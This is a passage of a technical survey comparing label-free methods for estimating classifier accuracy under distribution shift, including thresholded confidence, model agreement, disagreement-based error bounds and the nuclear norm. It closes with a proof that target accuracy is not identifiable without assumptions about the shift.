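| ImageNet, synthetic | 24.6 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 7.9 | 3.3 / 2.5 | 2.6 / 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic | 16.5 / 11.9 | 13.9 / 11.1 | 4.7 / 4.3 | 4.2 / 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 33.5 / 12.8 | 5.9 / 4.5 | 3.1 / 2.7 | 3.0 / 2.7 |
| Cell images | 7.9 / 4.8 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 4.4 / 4.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 8.0 / 2.4 | 2.4 / 2.3 | 1.7 / 1.6 | 1.6 / 1.6 |
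| Toxic comments | 16.8 / 11.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 7.1 / 7.1 | 7.1 / 7.1 |
| Living-17, same subtypes | 18.3 / 10.5 | 14.4 / 10.1 | 4.6 / 4.0 | 3.8 / 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 35.7 / 26.1 | 31.7 / 25.7 | 16.2 / 14.5 | 13.0 / 11.4 |
| Entity-13, new subtypes | 38.3 / 21.6 | 32.4 / 21.2 | 13.6 / 10.3 | 12.3 / 6.6 |
| Nonliving-26, same subtypes | 26.4 / 16.1 | 19.9 / 15.6 | 10.9 / 10.2 | 10.1 / 10.3 |
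| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 41.7 / 29.9 | 35.1 / 29.3 | 21.7 / 20.1 | 19.1 / 18.3 |

Both versions of the threshold method had smaller errors than the two baselines on all 20 combinations, even when only the baselines used temperature scaling. On natural shifts of ImageNet, the best version was off by 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 for scaled average confidence and 6.2 for model agreement, which requires training a second network. An error of 0.8 points would be small enough for a hospital with a margin of five points. The advantage was much smaller where the baselines were already accurate, as on the Amazon reviews.

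Garg and colleagues repeated the image experiments with a 50-layer ResNet and got similar results except on the cell images, where scaled average confidence had an error of 5.2 points and the scaled entropy version had an error of 5.6. That difference is well within the variation between random seeds.

### Choosing between the two scores

All four versions give the same estimate for toxic comments, because the task has two classes. The two scores performed similarly on most other datasets, but not on ImageNet. After temperature scaling, entropy was better on ImageNet's natural shifts (0.8 points against 2.2) and worse on its synthetic ones (4.9 against 2.5). The ResNet showed the same pattern, with 0.7 against 1.9 on natural shifts and 5.1 against 2.6 on synthetic ones, so the pattern is probably not due to chance.

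Temperature scaling caused the bad result on synthetic shifts. Without it, entropy had an error of 2.6 points there, lower than that of the maximum softmax probability. But scaling helped entropy on the natural shifts of the same dataset, so it is hard to give a general rule. A hospital that chose its score using artificially corrupted X-rays could well pick the worse one for a real change of scanner. Computing both estimates takes almost no computation, though, and if they fall on opposite sides of the hospital's limit, that is a good reason to pay for some labels.

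### New subtypes

The errors on BREEDS were far larger. With familiar subtypes, the entropy version was off by 4.2 points on Living-17 and 10.3 on Nonliving-26. With new subtypes, the errors rose to 11.4 and 18.3. Average confidence did much worse, but an error of 18 points is still too large for an estimate used to approve a model.

One likely reason is that a network can place an unfamiliar subtype in the wrong class with high confidence. Each such image adds a wrong prediction above the threshold without adding a correct one below it to offset the error, so the estimate is too high. In a hospital, the unfamiliar subtype could be a form of a disease that was missing from the developers' data. A new scanner may be closer to the shifts on which the method does well. But the estimate is a single percentage in both cases, so the hospital can't tell from it which kind of shift has occurred.

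Garg and colleagues also checked whether a regression would do better here. They fitted a line to the difference of confidences on shifted images of familiar subtypes, then applied it to new subtypes. They compared it with the threshold on the maximum softmax probability, which had no access to the shifted labels. (The threshold's errors in this experiment were somewhat lower than in the main one.)

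| New subtypes in | Direct difference | Difference with regression | Threshold on maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 24.3 | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| Nonliving-26 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| Entity-13 | 22.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Entity-30 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 |

The regression removed a large part of the error, and on Nonliving-26 it was slightly better than the threshold. On the other three benchmarks it was worse, despite the extra labels. The regression line for familiar subtypes lay in a different place from the line for new ones. Guillory and colleagues had the same problem when they applied a regression fitted on blurred photographs to sketches.

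### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Average thresholded confidence has since become a standard baseline, but other groups have had more mixed results with it. It did well when Li and colleagues, a medical imaging team, tested it on classifiers trained on data where some classes were much rarer than others. Over 197 shifts of small photographs and skin lesion images, its mean absolute error was 4.4 points, against 7.3 for average confidence with temperature scaling.

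Li and colleagues reduced the error further by giving each predicted class its own threshold. The melanoma threshold, for example, is set so that among the validation images the classifier labels as melanoma, the share with confidence above the threshold equals the accuracy of those labels. Separate thresholds help because classifiers trained on imbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. They brought the error down to 3.5 points, and fitting a separate temperature for each class before setting the thresholds brought it down to 2.9. If a very rare class has too few validation images for this, Li and colleagues suggest sharing one parameter among several classes.

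The average error of 8.5 points that the other team of Li and colleagues measured over 18 groups of shifted images was nearly the same for both scores, and it conceals a wide spread. On ImageNet their results resemble the original ones, and entropy was again better on natural shifts (1.5 against 2.5) and worse on synthetic ones (4.1 against 2.6). On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, however, the threshold method had errors of 14.1 and 14.2 points, no better than average confidence at 14.2. On handwritten digits, average confidence was the worst of the three estimates in the original tests and the best in the new ones:

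| Handwritten digits | Average confidence | Threshold on maximum softmax | Threshold on negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, with temperature scaling | 14.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Li and colleagues | 2.0 | 10.3 | 13.8 |

It isn't clear why. The two teams used different kinds of network for the digits. Li and colleagues also averaged over networks saved at various stages of training, while Garg and colleagues got their main results from fully trained ones. The stage of training may not be the explanation, because Garg and colleagues mention that stopping training early did not change their findings. Whatever the cause, a small error for one classifier on a dataset does not guarantee a small error for every classifier on that dataset.

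Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, also found large differences between networks. They compared 12 scores by how well a straight line relates each one to true accuracy over many test sets. They measured this with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect line and 0 for no linear relationship. A score that is always ten points too high can still have an $R^2$ of 1. Average thresholded confidence had an average $R^2$ of 0.89. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, its $R^2$ was 0.98 for a DenseNet but only 0.41 for ConvNeXt, a more recent design. The nuclear norm had the highest $R^2$ overall, at 0.98. It is computed from the whole table of predicted probabilities and is high when predictions are both confident and spread over many classes.

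The same researchers used the scores to rank different models within a dataset. For ImageNet models, the rank correlation between average thresholded confidence and true accuracy averaged 0.94 over six shifted test sets. For 45 models that detect tumors in tissue slides, tested on slides from another hospital, the correlation was 0.11, so the scores would have given a hospital almost no help in choosing among them.

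Average thresholded confidence fails worst when a classifier has become very inaccurate. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* tested eight detectors that look for ships and buoys in radar echoes from the sea. Each was trained on one recording and tested on 70 others, made at different hours and in different sea conditions. Most recordings were easy and would have dominated an ordinary average, so the researchers grouped the recordings by the detector's true error rate, computed the mean absolute error of the estimates in each group, and averaged the groups with equal weight. By this measure, average thresholded confidence was off by 27.1 points with two classes, and average confidence by 32.2. With five classes, average thresholded confidence was off by 31 to 32 points. It did reasonably well on easy recordings but badly underestimated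 the error rate on hard ones, where someone would want to withdraw the detector.

Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, reports an even larger error. Graph neural networks classify items in a network, such as products that customers buy together, partly from the items they are linked to. To recalibrate them without labels, Bahi computed average thresholded confidence and a second estimate based on how often predictions stayed the same under small changes to the input. Bahi then used the lower of the two. After Bahi added noise to data on Amazon products, the lower estimate was 81% and the true accuracy was 38%, so average thresholded confidence was at least 43 points too high. Choosing a temperature to match the lower estimate raised the calibration error from 8.5 to 43.2 points. Bahi suggests that shifts may be harder to detect in these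 networks because changes to an item also affect the predictions for items linked to it.

Several newer methods do better by keeping the threshold and replacing the score. In the radar tests, the researchers measured how much probability must move to turn the detector's outputs into the mix of labels in the training data. Averaging this amount over the samples gave an error of 3.8 points with two classes, and counting the samples whose amount exceeded a fitted threshold gave an error of 2.2. This approach presumably works best when the mix of labels stays about the same. On the 18 groups of images, a similar method had an error of 7.7 points without a threshold and 6.7 with one. The method Li and colleagues proposed in the same study had an error of 6.5. It combines the classifier's probabilities with those of CLIP, a model trained on a broad collection of images and captions, and scores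 each prediction by how well it agrees with the combination. A threshold fitted on source data then converts the scores into an accuracy estimate, as in step 2.

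## Confidence compared with agreement between models and other signals

If two networks trained for the same task give different labels to the same X-ray, at least one of them is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true label. Several methods estimate accuracy from model agreement, which is the share of inputs on which independently trained models make the same prediction.

### When disagreement equals error

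The disagreement rate of two networks is one minus their agreement. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of a dataset could have a disagreement rate of zero, if they make identical mistakes, or as high as 20%, if they never fail on the same image. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate was usually close to the error rate. They trained pairs of networks with the same design on the same images, changing only the initial weights or the order of the training data. For an 18-layer ResNet trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement 30.7% when only the initial weights differed. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported a similar match in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets. The match is more surprising when both networks are trained on the same data, because one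 would expect them to share most of their mistakes.

The explanation depends on calibration. Suppose someone trains the network many times to choose between two classes and records, for each image, the share $q$ of runs that predict the first class. These shares are the confidence of an ensemble in which every run has one vote. Now take all the images with the same $q$. Two runs picked at random disagree on such an image with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the ensemble is calibrated, a fraction $q$ of these images really belong to the first class. A random run is wrong on those with probability $1-q$ and wrong on the rest with probability $q$, so its error rate is

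$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

With $q = 0.8$, disagreement and error are both 32% over the whole group, but not on any single image. A random run has a 20% chance of being wrong on an image from the first class and an 80% chance on an image from the second, which averages to 32% over the group.

With more than two classes, the argument requires a version of calibration that covers the ensemble's confidence in every class, not just the top one. Jiang and colleagues call the deviation from this calibration the class-aggregated calibration error, and prove that the gap between expected disagreement and expected error can't exceed this calibration error. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the gap ranged from 1.2 to 3.3 points and the calibration error from 4.4 to 10.1.

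Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The ensemble has to be calibrated on the target data, and checking this requires target labels, which could be used to measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Using disagreement therefore requires the same kind of assumption as using average confidence, although an ensemble's votes may satisfy it better than one network's softmax output. Kirsch and Gal also found, with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, that calibration got worse as disagreement increased and was worse still on shifted images. The gap between error and disagreement leveled off, however, so calibration doesn't fully explain why the two are so close.

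The evidence that disagreement between models tracks error under distribution shift is mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of 50-layer ResNets on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. When the networks had first been trained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. The disagreement rate alone can't be used to tell these failures from the successes. If a new scanner leaves a mark that leads every network to the same wrong diagnosis, disagreement will be close to zero on those images.

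### Agreement-on-the-line

One way around this is to stop treating agreement as an estimate of accuracy, and only ask how much it changes from the source data to the target data. Miller and colleagues had found that for many shifts, the source and target accuracies of different models lie close to a straight line. Anyone who knows the line can read off a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting it takes target labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, discovered that the agreement of pairs of networks usually lies close to the same line:

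$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_T) \approx a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S) + b$$

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_T) \approx a \cdot \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_S) + b$$

Here $\text{agr}_S$ and $\text{agr}_T$ are the rates at which two networks agree on source and target data. The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, which makes the points fit a line better. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2.

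Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit $a$ and $b$ to the agreements of many pairs and then apply them to each network's source accuracy. Suppose the fit gives $a = 0.8$ and $b = -0.3$. A network with 90% source accuracy has a probit of 1.28. The line maps this to 0.73, which corresponds to an estimated target accuracy of 77%.

This simple version uses a network's own agreement with the others only through the fitted line. A refined version uses it directly. Write $v_i$ for the probit of network $i$'s source accuracy and $u_i$ for the unknown probit of its target accuracy. Eliminating $b$ from the two lines gives one equation for each pair of networks:

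$$\frac{u_i + u_j}{2} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_T) + a\left(\frac{v_i + v_j}{2} - \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_S)\right)$$

Three networks form three pairs, which give just enough equations to solve for the three unknown accuracies. With more networks, there are more equations than unknowns, so the method finds the best fit.

Baek and colleagues tested this on at least 150 networks for most shifts and on 50 for ImageNet-V2. The table gives mean absolute errors in points for some of their target datasets. The threshold method is average thresholded confidence with negative entropy.

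| Target data | Agreement-on-the-line, refined | Threshold method | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (a repeat of CIFAR-10) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with added snow | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Cell images | 0.3 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| Tissue slides | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

Plain agreement, which uses the agreement rate as the accuracy estimate, was clearly worse than the fitted line on every dataset. The threshold method was about as good as the line on most of the easier shifts, but Baek and colleagues found that it often failed for the less accurate networks, where the line still worked.

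The last two rows are the shifts for which the networks' accuracies do not lie on a line. Their agreements do not lie on one either, and this is something a hospital can check without labels. The $R^2$ of the agreement line was at least 0.97 on six of the shifts where the method worked, but 0.42 on the wildlife images and 0.23 on the tissue slides. None of the confidence methods gives a comparable warning. It is a pity that the tissue slides, which come from a different hospital, are among the failures, since they are the closest to the second hospital's situation. There the hospital would at least know not to rely on the estimate. (On the wildlife images, average confidence was slightly better than the line, with an error of 4.5 points.)

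The agreement line and the accuracy line seem to coincide only for neural networks. For logistic regression, random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers, the lines had different slopes and positions, so a clinic that predicts strokes with one of these models would get a wrong estimate of the model's accuracy.

Few hospitals have 150 networks to compare. Baek and colleagues suggest comparing copies of one network saved at different stages of its training. With copies from a single training run, the error in estimated accuracy was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2. These errors are somewhat larger than with independent networks, but saving the copies takes a developer almost no extra effort.

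Foundation models make it harder to get networks that differ enough from each other, because developers usually adapt them with a little extra training and the adapted copies tend to make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of making the copies differ: random starting weights for the last layer, a different order of the training data, and different samples of it. Only random starting weights reliably made the two lines match. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimate's error was 15% of the true accuracy with random starting weights and 37% with a different data order. Copies made in the other two ways agreed almost as often on the target data as on the source data, so someone who trains several copies in the most convenient way could get an estimate that is much too high.

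### An upper bound on the error

Every method so far gives a best estimate of accuracy, which tends to be too high. A hospital deciding whether to approve a model might prefer an error rate that the model almost certainly won't exceed. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) derives one by training a second classifier, the critic, to disagree with the model as much as possible.

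Write $\epsilon_S(h, h')$ and $\epsilon_T(h, h')$ for the disagreement rates of two classifiers on source and target data. Their disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(h, h') = \epsilon_T(h, h') - \epsilon_S(h, h')$$

The true labels can take the place of one of the classifiers. Let $y^*$ be the rule that gives every input its true label. Disagreement with $y^*$ is simply error, so the target error of $h$ is its source error plus $\Delta(h, y^*)$. Nobody knows $y^*$ on the target data. But if some critic $h'$ has a discrepancy at least as large as that of $y^*$, then

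$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h, h')$$

The critic therefore trains to agree with the classifier on source data and to disagree with it on target data. Suppose the X-ray classifier has a source error of 10%, and the best critic disagrees with it on 3% of source images and 21% of target images. The discrepancy is 18 points, so the target error should be at most 28%. The final bound also has a term for random sampling error:

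$$\sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\, n_S\, n_T}}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability that sampling error alone breaks the bound. With 5,000 source images, 5,000 target images and $\delta$ at 1%, this adds 4.8 points, for a bound of about 33%. With 1,000 of each it would add 10.7.

The bound is only "almost" provable because it assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg use a linear critic, which can only draw flat boundaries through the network's features or logits. They argue that even a critic this simple should find a larger discrepancy, because it is chosen to make the classifier look bad and the true labels are not. This is plausible, but apart from sampling error the assumption is equivalent to the bound.

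They tested it on 11 image benchmarks. The table covers networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, which are discussed below. "Safe" means the true error was no higher than the estimate.

| Method | Mean absolute error (points) | Share of estimates that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 17% |
| Threshold on negative entropy | 6.7 | 30% |
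| Bound, critic on features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Bound, critic on logits | 15.0 | 99% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |

The threshold method overestimated accuracy on 70% of the shifts, by an average of 8.4 points, which is a serious weakness in a method for approving models. The bound on the logits was almost always safe because it underestimated accuracy, but it was off by 15 points on average. Part of this error came from small test sets, some with only 68 images, where the sampling term is very large. Even so, a hospital that relied on the bound with a margin of five points would reject many good models.

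A simpler method subtracts a fixed safety allowance from an ordinary estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg fitted the allowance on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out. The adjusted estimates fell slightly short of the intended level of safety, and their average error was larger than the bound's.

The bound is less reliable for networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, which use unlabeled target data to make the network's features similar for source and target images. A linear critic is then unlikely to be able to agree with the network on source images while disagreeing on target images, however wrong the network is. For these networks, the version computed on logits was safe on only 75% of the shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this from the bound's assumption. A hospital can ask the developer whether a model was trained this way.

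Another weakness is the loss used to train the critic. A computer can't directly maximize the number of disagreements, so the critic minimizes a smooth loss instead. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss compares the critic's logit for the classifier's class with the average of its other logits. Say the critic gives the classifier's class a logit of 1 and the other two classes 3 and −3. It predicts the class with 3, so it already disagrees with the classifier, but the other two logits average 0, so the loss still treats the case as closer to agreement. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, minimizing this loss perfectly can still miss the largest discrepancy. The bound is then too low and may be false.

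Their replacement penalizes only the probability $p_y$ that the critic gives to the classifier's class, with the loss $-\log(1 - p_y)$. It produced the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and network. With either loss, however, the bounds failed more often than they should when $\delta$ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, but they had left out of that check domain-adversarial networks, which Marchant and colleagues included.

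### One rule, three scores

These results don't show whether agreement is the better score, because the methods also differ in their rules. To test this, Trivedi and colleagues used the thresholding rule from average thresholded confidence for all three scores.

One score was the maximum softmax probability. Another was local manifold smoothness, which measures how often the classifier $F$ keeps its prediction when someone alters the image slightly. For $k$ altered copies $x'_1, \dots, x'_k$ of an image $x$, it is

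$$s_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[F(x'_j) = F(x)]$$

The copies came from RandAugment, a standard tool that applies random changes such as rotations and shifts in color. The last score was model agreement. With $r$ independently trained networks, of which $F_0$ is the one under test,

$$s_{\text{agree}}(x) = \frac{1}{r-1} \sum_{i=1}^{r-1} \mathbb{1}[F_i(x) = F_0(x)]$$

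If seven of nine other networks give an image the same label as $F_0$, the image's agreement score is 0.78. The experiments used ten altered copies and ten networks, so each score can take only ten or eleven values. A threshold can therefore match the source accuracy only roughly.

All the networks were 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The target data were CIFAR-10.1, which differs mildly from the training data; STL10, a collection of photographs that differs much more; and copies of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives mean absolute errors in points, averaged over ten random seeds.

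| Target data | Confidence | Smoothness | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 14.9 | 34.4 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.2 | 9.6 | 0.5 |
| Corruption, severity 1 | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.2 |
| Corruption, severity 3 | 4.8 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| Corruption, severity 5 | 6.6 | 27.4 | 5.2 |

Agreement was the best score in every row. Its lead was largest on STL10 and small on the most severe corruptions, where its error was more than three times as high as at severity 3. Smoothness was the worst by a wide margin. A network that has learned to ignore rotations will make the same prediction on a rotated image whether or not that prediction is right, so smoothness is only useful if the alterations resemble the real shift. Suitable alterations are difficult to choose without target labels.

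The comparison on STL10 is not quite even, because the paper lists a true accuracy of 54.8% for confidence and smoothness but 59.9% for agreement. It apparently compared the agreement estimate with the accuracy of the whole ensemble instead of a single network. Measured against the single network, the agreement estimate's error of 4.2 points would become about 1 point if the estimate was too low, or about 9 if it was too high. Agreement would still beat confidence, though perhaps by less than the table shows.

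Trivedi and colleagues also damaged the training data in three ways. They blurred all the images slightly and added noise, removed 20% of the cars and birds, or gave 5% of the images a random label. In a further variant of agreement, they deliberately mislabeled 2% of the training images so that the networks would learn slightly different functions. The errors on STL10 were:

| Training data | Confidence | Smoothness | Agreement | Agreement, 2% mislabeled |
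|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.9 | 34.4 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Blurred and noisy | 10.1 | 30.3 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Fewer cars and birds | 13.3 | 33.0 | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| 5% random labels | 18.0 | 35.7 | 7.1 | 6.0 |

The order of the scores never changed. Random labels did the most harm, which matters for hospitals because diagnoses in medical records are often wrong. Confidence gave better estimates after training on blurred images. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the noise kept the networks from relying on superficial cues. In a separate experiment with such cues, all three scores could fail badly.

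Mislabeling 2% of the images reduced the error on STL10 in every case. For clean data, it lowered the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than a point. It didn't always help on the mild shift, where the error with clean training data rose from 0.5 to 1.8 points. Like the results for foundation models, this suggests that agreement works best when the networks' mistakes can differ enough.

### Whether several models are worth the cost

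The benefit of adding networks leveled off at about four, although larger ensembles gave steadier results. Four networks take four times as much computation to train and run as one. The extra computation is small for an 18-layer ResNet on tiny photographs but can be prohibitive for a large model. A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually can't train more of them because it has neither the training data nor the training program, so the developer would have to supply the extra networks. However, agreement needs only the predicted labels, so it works for products that don't report their probabilities.

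The evidence that agreement is worth the extra work is also narrow. Trivedi and colleagues tested one network design on one source dataset, CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and their confidence score was the maximum softmax probability rather than negative entropy. Garg and colleagues found that a threshold on entropy gave much better estimates than plain agreement on natural shifts of ImageNet. The two results are compatible, because Garg and colleagues used the agreement rate itself as the accuracy estimate, while Trivedi and colleagues fitted a threshold to it. But a hospital can't conclude from the CIFAR-10 results that agreement will beat a well-chosen confidence score on its X-rays. Agreement seems most worthwhile when the developer already has several networks or can save copies during training.

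### Measuring the spread of predictions

Another signal from a single network is how its predictions are distributed across classes. When the data shifts, a classifier often starts to assign most inputs to a few classes. If it used to find pneumonia in a fifth of X-rays and now finds it in nearly all of them, something is probably wrong, even if its confidence hasn't changed. Average confidence can't detect this because it is calculated from each prediction separately.

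The nuclear norm takes account of both confidence and spread. Put the softmax outputs for $n$ inputs and $k$ classes into a matrix $P$ with one row per input and one column per class. The nuclear norm $\lVert P \rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $P^\top P$. Deng and colleagues scale it so that the maximum is 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n, k) \cdot n}}$$

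Here are two possible outputs for four images and two classes:

$$P_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \qquad P_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Average confidence is 80% for both $P_1$ and $P_2$. The singular values of $P_1$ are 1.41 and 0.85, which add up to 2.26. Dividing by $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83, gives a score of 0.80. All the rows of $P_2$ are the same, so it has only one singular value above zero, 1.65, and its score is 0.58. Raising every 80% in $P_1$ to 100% would bring its score to 1. The score therefore falls both when the network becomes less confident and when its predictions are concentrated in one class.

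Converting a score to an accuracy requires a line fitted to labeled, shifted datasets, as in the regression on the difference of confidences, because a score of 0.80 does not mean an accuracy of 80%. Of the 12 scores in the 2025 comparison, the nuclear norm was the most consistent, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.96 for all 16 combinations of network and benchmark. For a 101-layer ResNet that identifies 200 species of birds, its $R^2$ was 0.99, compared with 0.46 for average thresholded confidence and 0.53 for average confidence. Average thresholded confidence was slightly better on one benchmark, which simulated effects such as fog and camera motion in three-dimensional scenes. Real photographs also fell close to the line that Deng and colleagues had fitted on artificial corruptions, so the nuclear norm may be affected less than the difference of confidences when the fitting data are of a different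 kind.

The main weakness of the nuclear norm is that it is higher when predictions are spread evenly across classes, even if the true labels are uneven. Suppose a classifier is certain and correct about 100 patients, of whom 95 are healthy and five are sick. Its score is 0.85, while an equally perfect classifier would score 1 if half the patients were sick. The score can therefore change with how common the disease is, even if accuracy stays the same. Deng and colleagues saw this effect when they made some ImageNet classes rarer than others. The nuclear norm remained reliable while the rarest class was at least 40% as common as the most common one, but became less reliable below that level. Average confidence and the difference of confidences remained closely related to accuracy throughout. Most diseases in a screening program are far rarer than that, so a hospital should be careful when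 using the nuclear norm there.

The nuclear norm can also rank candidate models on one unlabeled dataset, and this requires no fitted line. Deng and colleagues ranked ImageNet models (including some that match images to captions), 65 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and several groups of models for WILDS datasets. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and true accuracy.

| Target data | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence | Nuclear norm |
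|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Six shifts of ImageNet, average | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 with heavy noise | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

On shifts close to the source data, average thresholded confidence ranked the models best, probably because its threshold is set from each model's source accuracy. On heavy noise and on the tissue slides, it was nearly useless, and the nuclear norm was much better. A correlation of 0.77 would help a hospital discard the weaker tumor detectors, but the highest-ranked one may not be the most accurate. The ranking also doesn't show whether any detector is accurate enough for the hospital, which would still need labels for some of its own slides before approving the highest-ranked one.

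## Why an estimate can be badly wrong

Every method so far has failed on some dataset. A better score might fix some of these failures, but Garg and colleagues prove that no score can fix all of them. Labeled source data and unlabeled target data aren't enough to determine a classifier's accuracy on the target, however much of both a hospital collects.

### Two answers from the same X-rays

Suppose there are only two kinds of X-ray, A and B. The classifier predicts 0 (healthy) for every A and 1 (sick) for every B. At the first hospital the two kinds are equally common, and the classifier is right on 90% of the A images and 70% of the B images, so its accuracy is 80%. At the second hospital only 20% of the images are A, and without labels the hospital can learn nothing else about the shift.

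If this is a covariate shift, an image of each kind has the same chance of showing disease as before. The classifier is still right on 90% of A and 70% of B, and only the mix has changed:

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.74$$

If it is a label shift, the number of sick patients has changed, but sick patients still produce the same mix of images as before, and so do healthy ones. The first hospital's data give both mixes. There, 45% of all images are A images of healthy patients and 15% are B images of healthy patients, so 60% of patients are healthy and three quarters of them have an A image. Of the 40% who are sick, one in eight has an A image. Let $q$ be the share of healthy patients at the second hospital. Since 20% of its images are A,

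$$0.75\,q + 0.125\,(1 - q) = 0.2$$

which gives $q = 0.12$. The classifier is right about healthy patients with an A image and sick patients with a B image, so its accuracy is

$$0.12 \times 0.75 + 0.88 \times 0.875 = 0.86$$

The table shows the share of all patients in each group.

| Image and true label | First hospital | Second, covariate shift | Second, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, healthy (right) | 45% | 18% | 9% |
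| A, sick (wrong) | 5% | 2% | 11% |
| B, healthy (wrong) | 15% | 24% | 3% |
| B, sick (right) | 35% | 56% | 77% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 74% | 86% |

The unlabeled images are the same in both cases, but with a tolerance of 80%, the hospital should reject the model in one and approve it in the other.

Average confidence doesn't avoid the problem. If the classifier is calibrated at the first hospital, with a confidence of 90% on A and 70% on B, its average confidence at the second is 74%. The difference of confidences gives 74% too. Both methods therefore give the covariate-shift answer here, whichever shift has occurred. (Average thresholded confidence can't give an answer at all, because with only two distinct scores no threshold has 80% of the source images above it.)

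The last two columns imply that 58% and 88% of the hospital's patients are sick, and its records may show which figure is closer. If the figure is close to 58%, the hospital can rule out label shift but can't confirm covariate shift, because other mixes of patients also have 20% A images and 58% sick patients. Across these mixes, the model's accuracy ranges from 38%, if every patient with an A image is sick, to 78%, if none is. That whole range is below 80%, so in this case knowing the prevalence would be enough to make the decision, though not to estimate the accuracy well.

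A few labels would also distinguish the two cases. The classifier is right on 90% of the A images under covariate shift but only 45% under label shift. With 20 labeled A images, we would expect 18 correct predictions under covariate shift and nine under label shift.

### The general result

Garg and colleagues consider an ideal situation in which someone knows the source distribution $p_s(x, y)$ and the distribution of target inputs $p_t(x)$ exactly, but not $p_t(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given an input on the target. A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it is compatible with the data and the assumptions. They prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the target is identifiable if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible $p_t(y \mid x)$.

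One direction is easy. If only one $p_t(y \mid x)$ is possible, the accuracy of any classifier $f$ follows from it:

$$\text{acc}_T = \sum_x p_t(x)\, p_t\big(f(x) \mid x\big)$$

For the other direction, suppose that two versions, $p$ and $p'$, are both still possible and that they differ on some inputs that occur in the target data. Take a problem with two classes, and consider the classifier that gives each input whichever label is more probable under $p$ than under $p'$. Where the two versions are equal, it can choose either label. The difference between its accuracy under $p$ and its accuracy under $p'$ is

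$$\sum_x p_t(x)\, \big|\, p(1 \mid x) - p'(1 \mid x) \,\big|$$

No term in this sum is negative, and at least one is positive, so the two accuracies differ. Both versions fit everything that is known, so we cannot tell from the data which accuracy is the true one.

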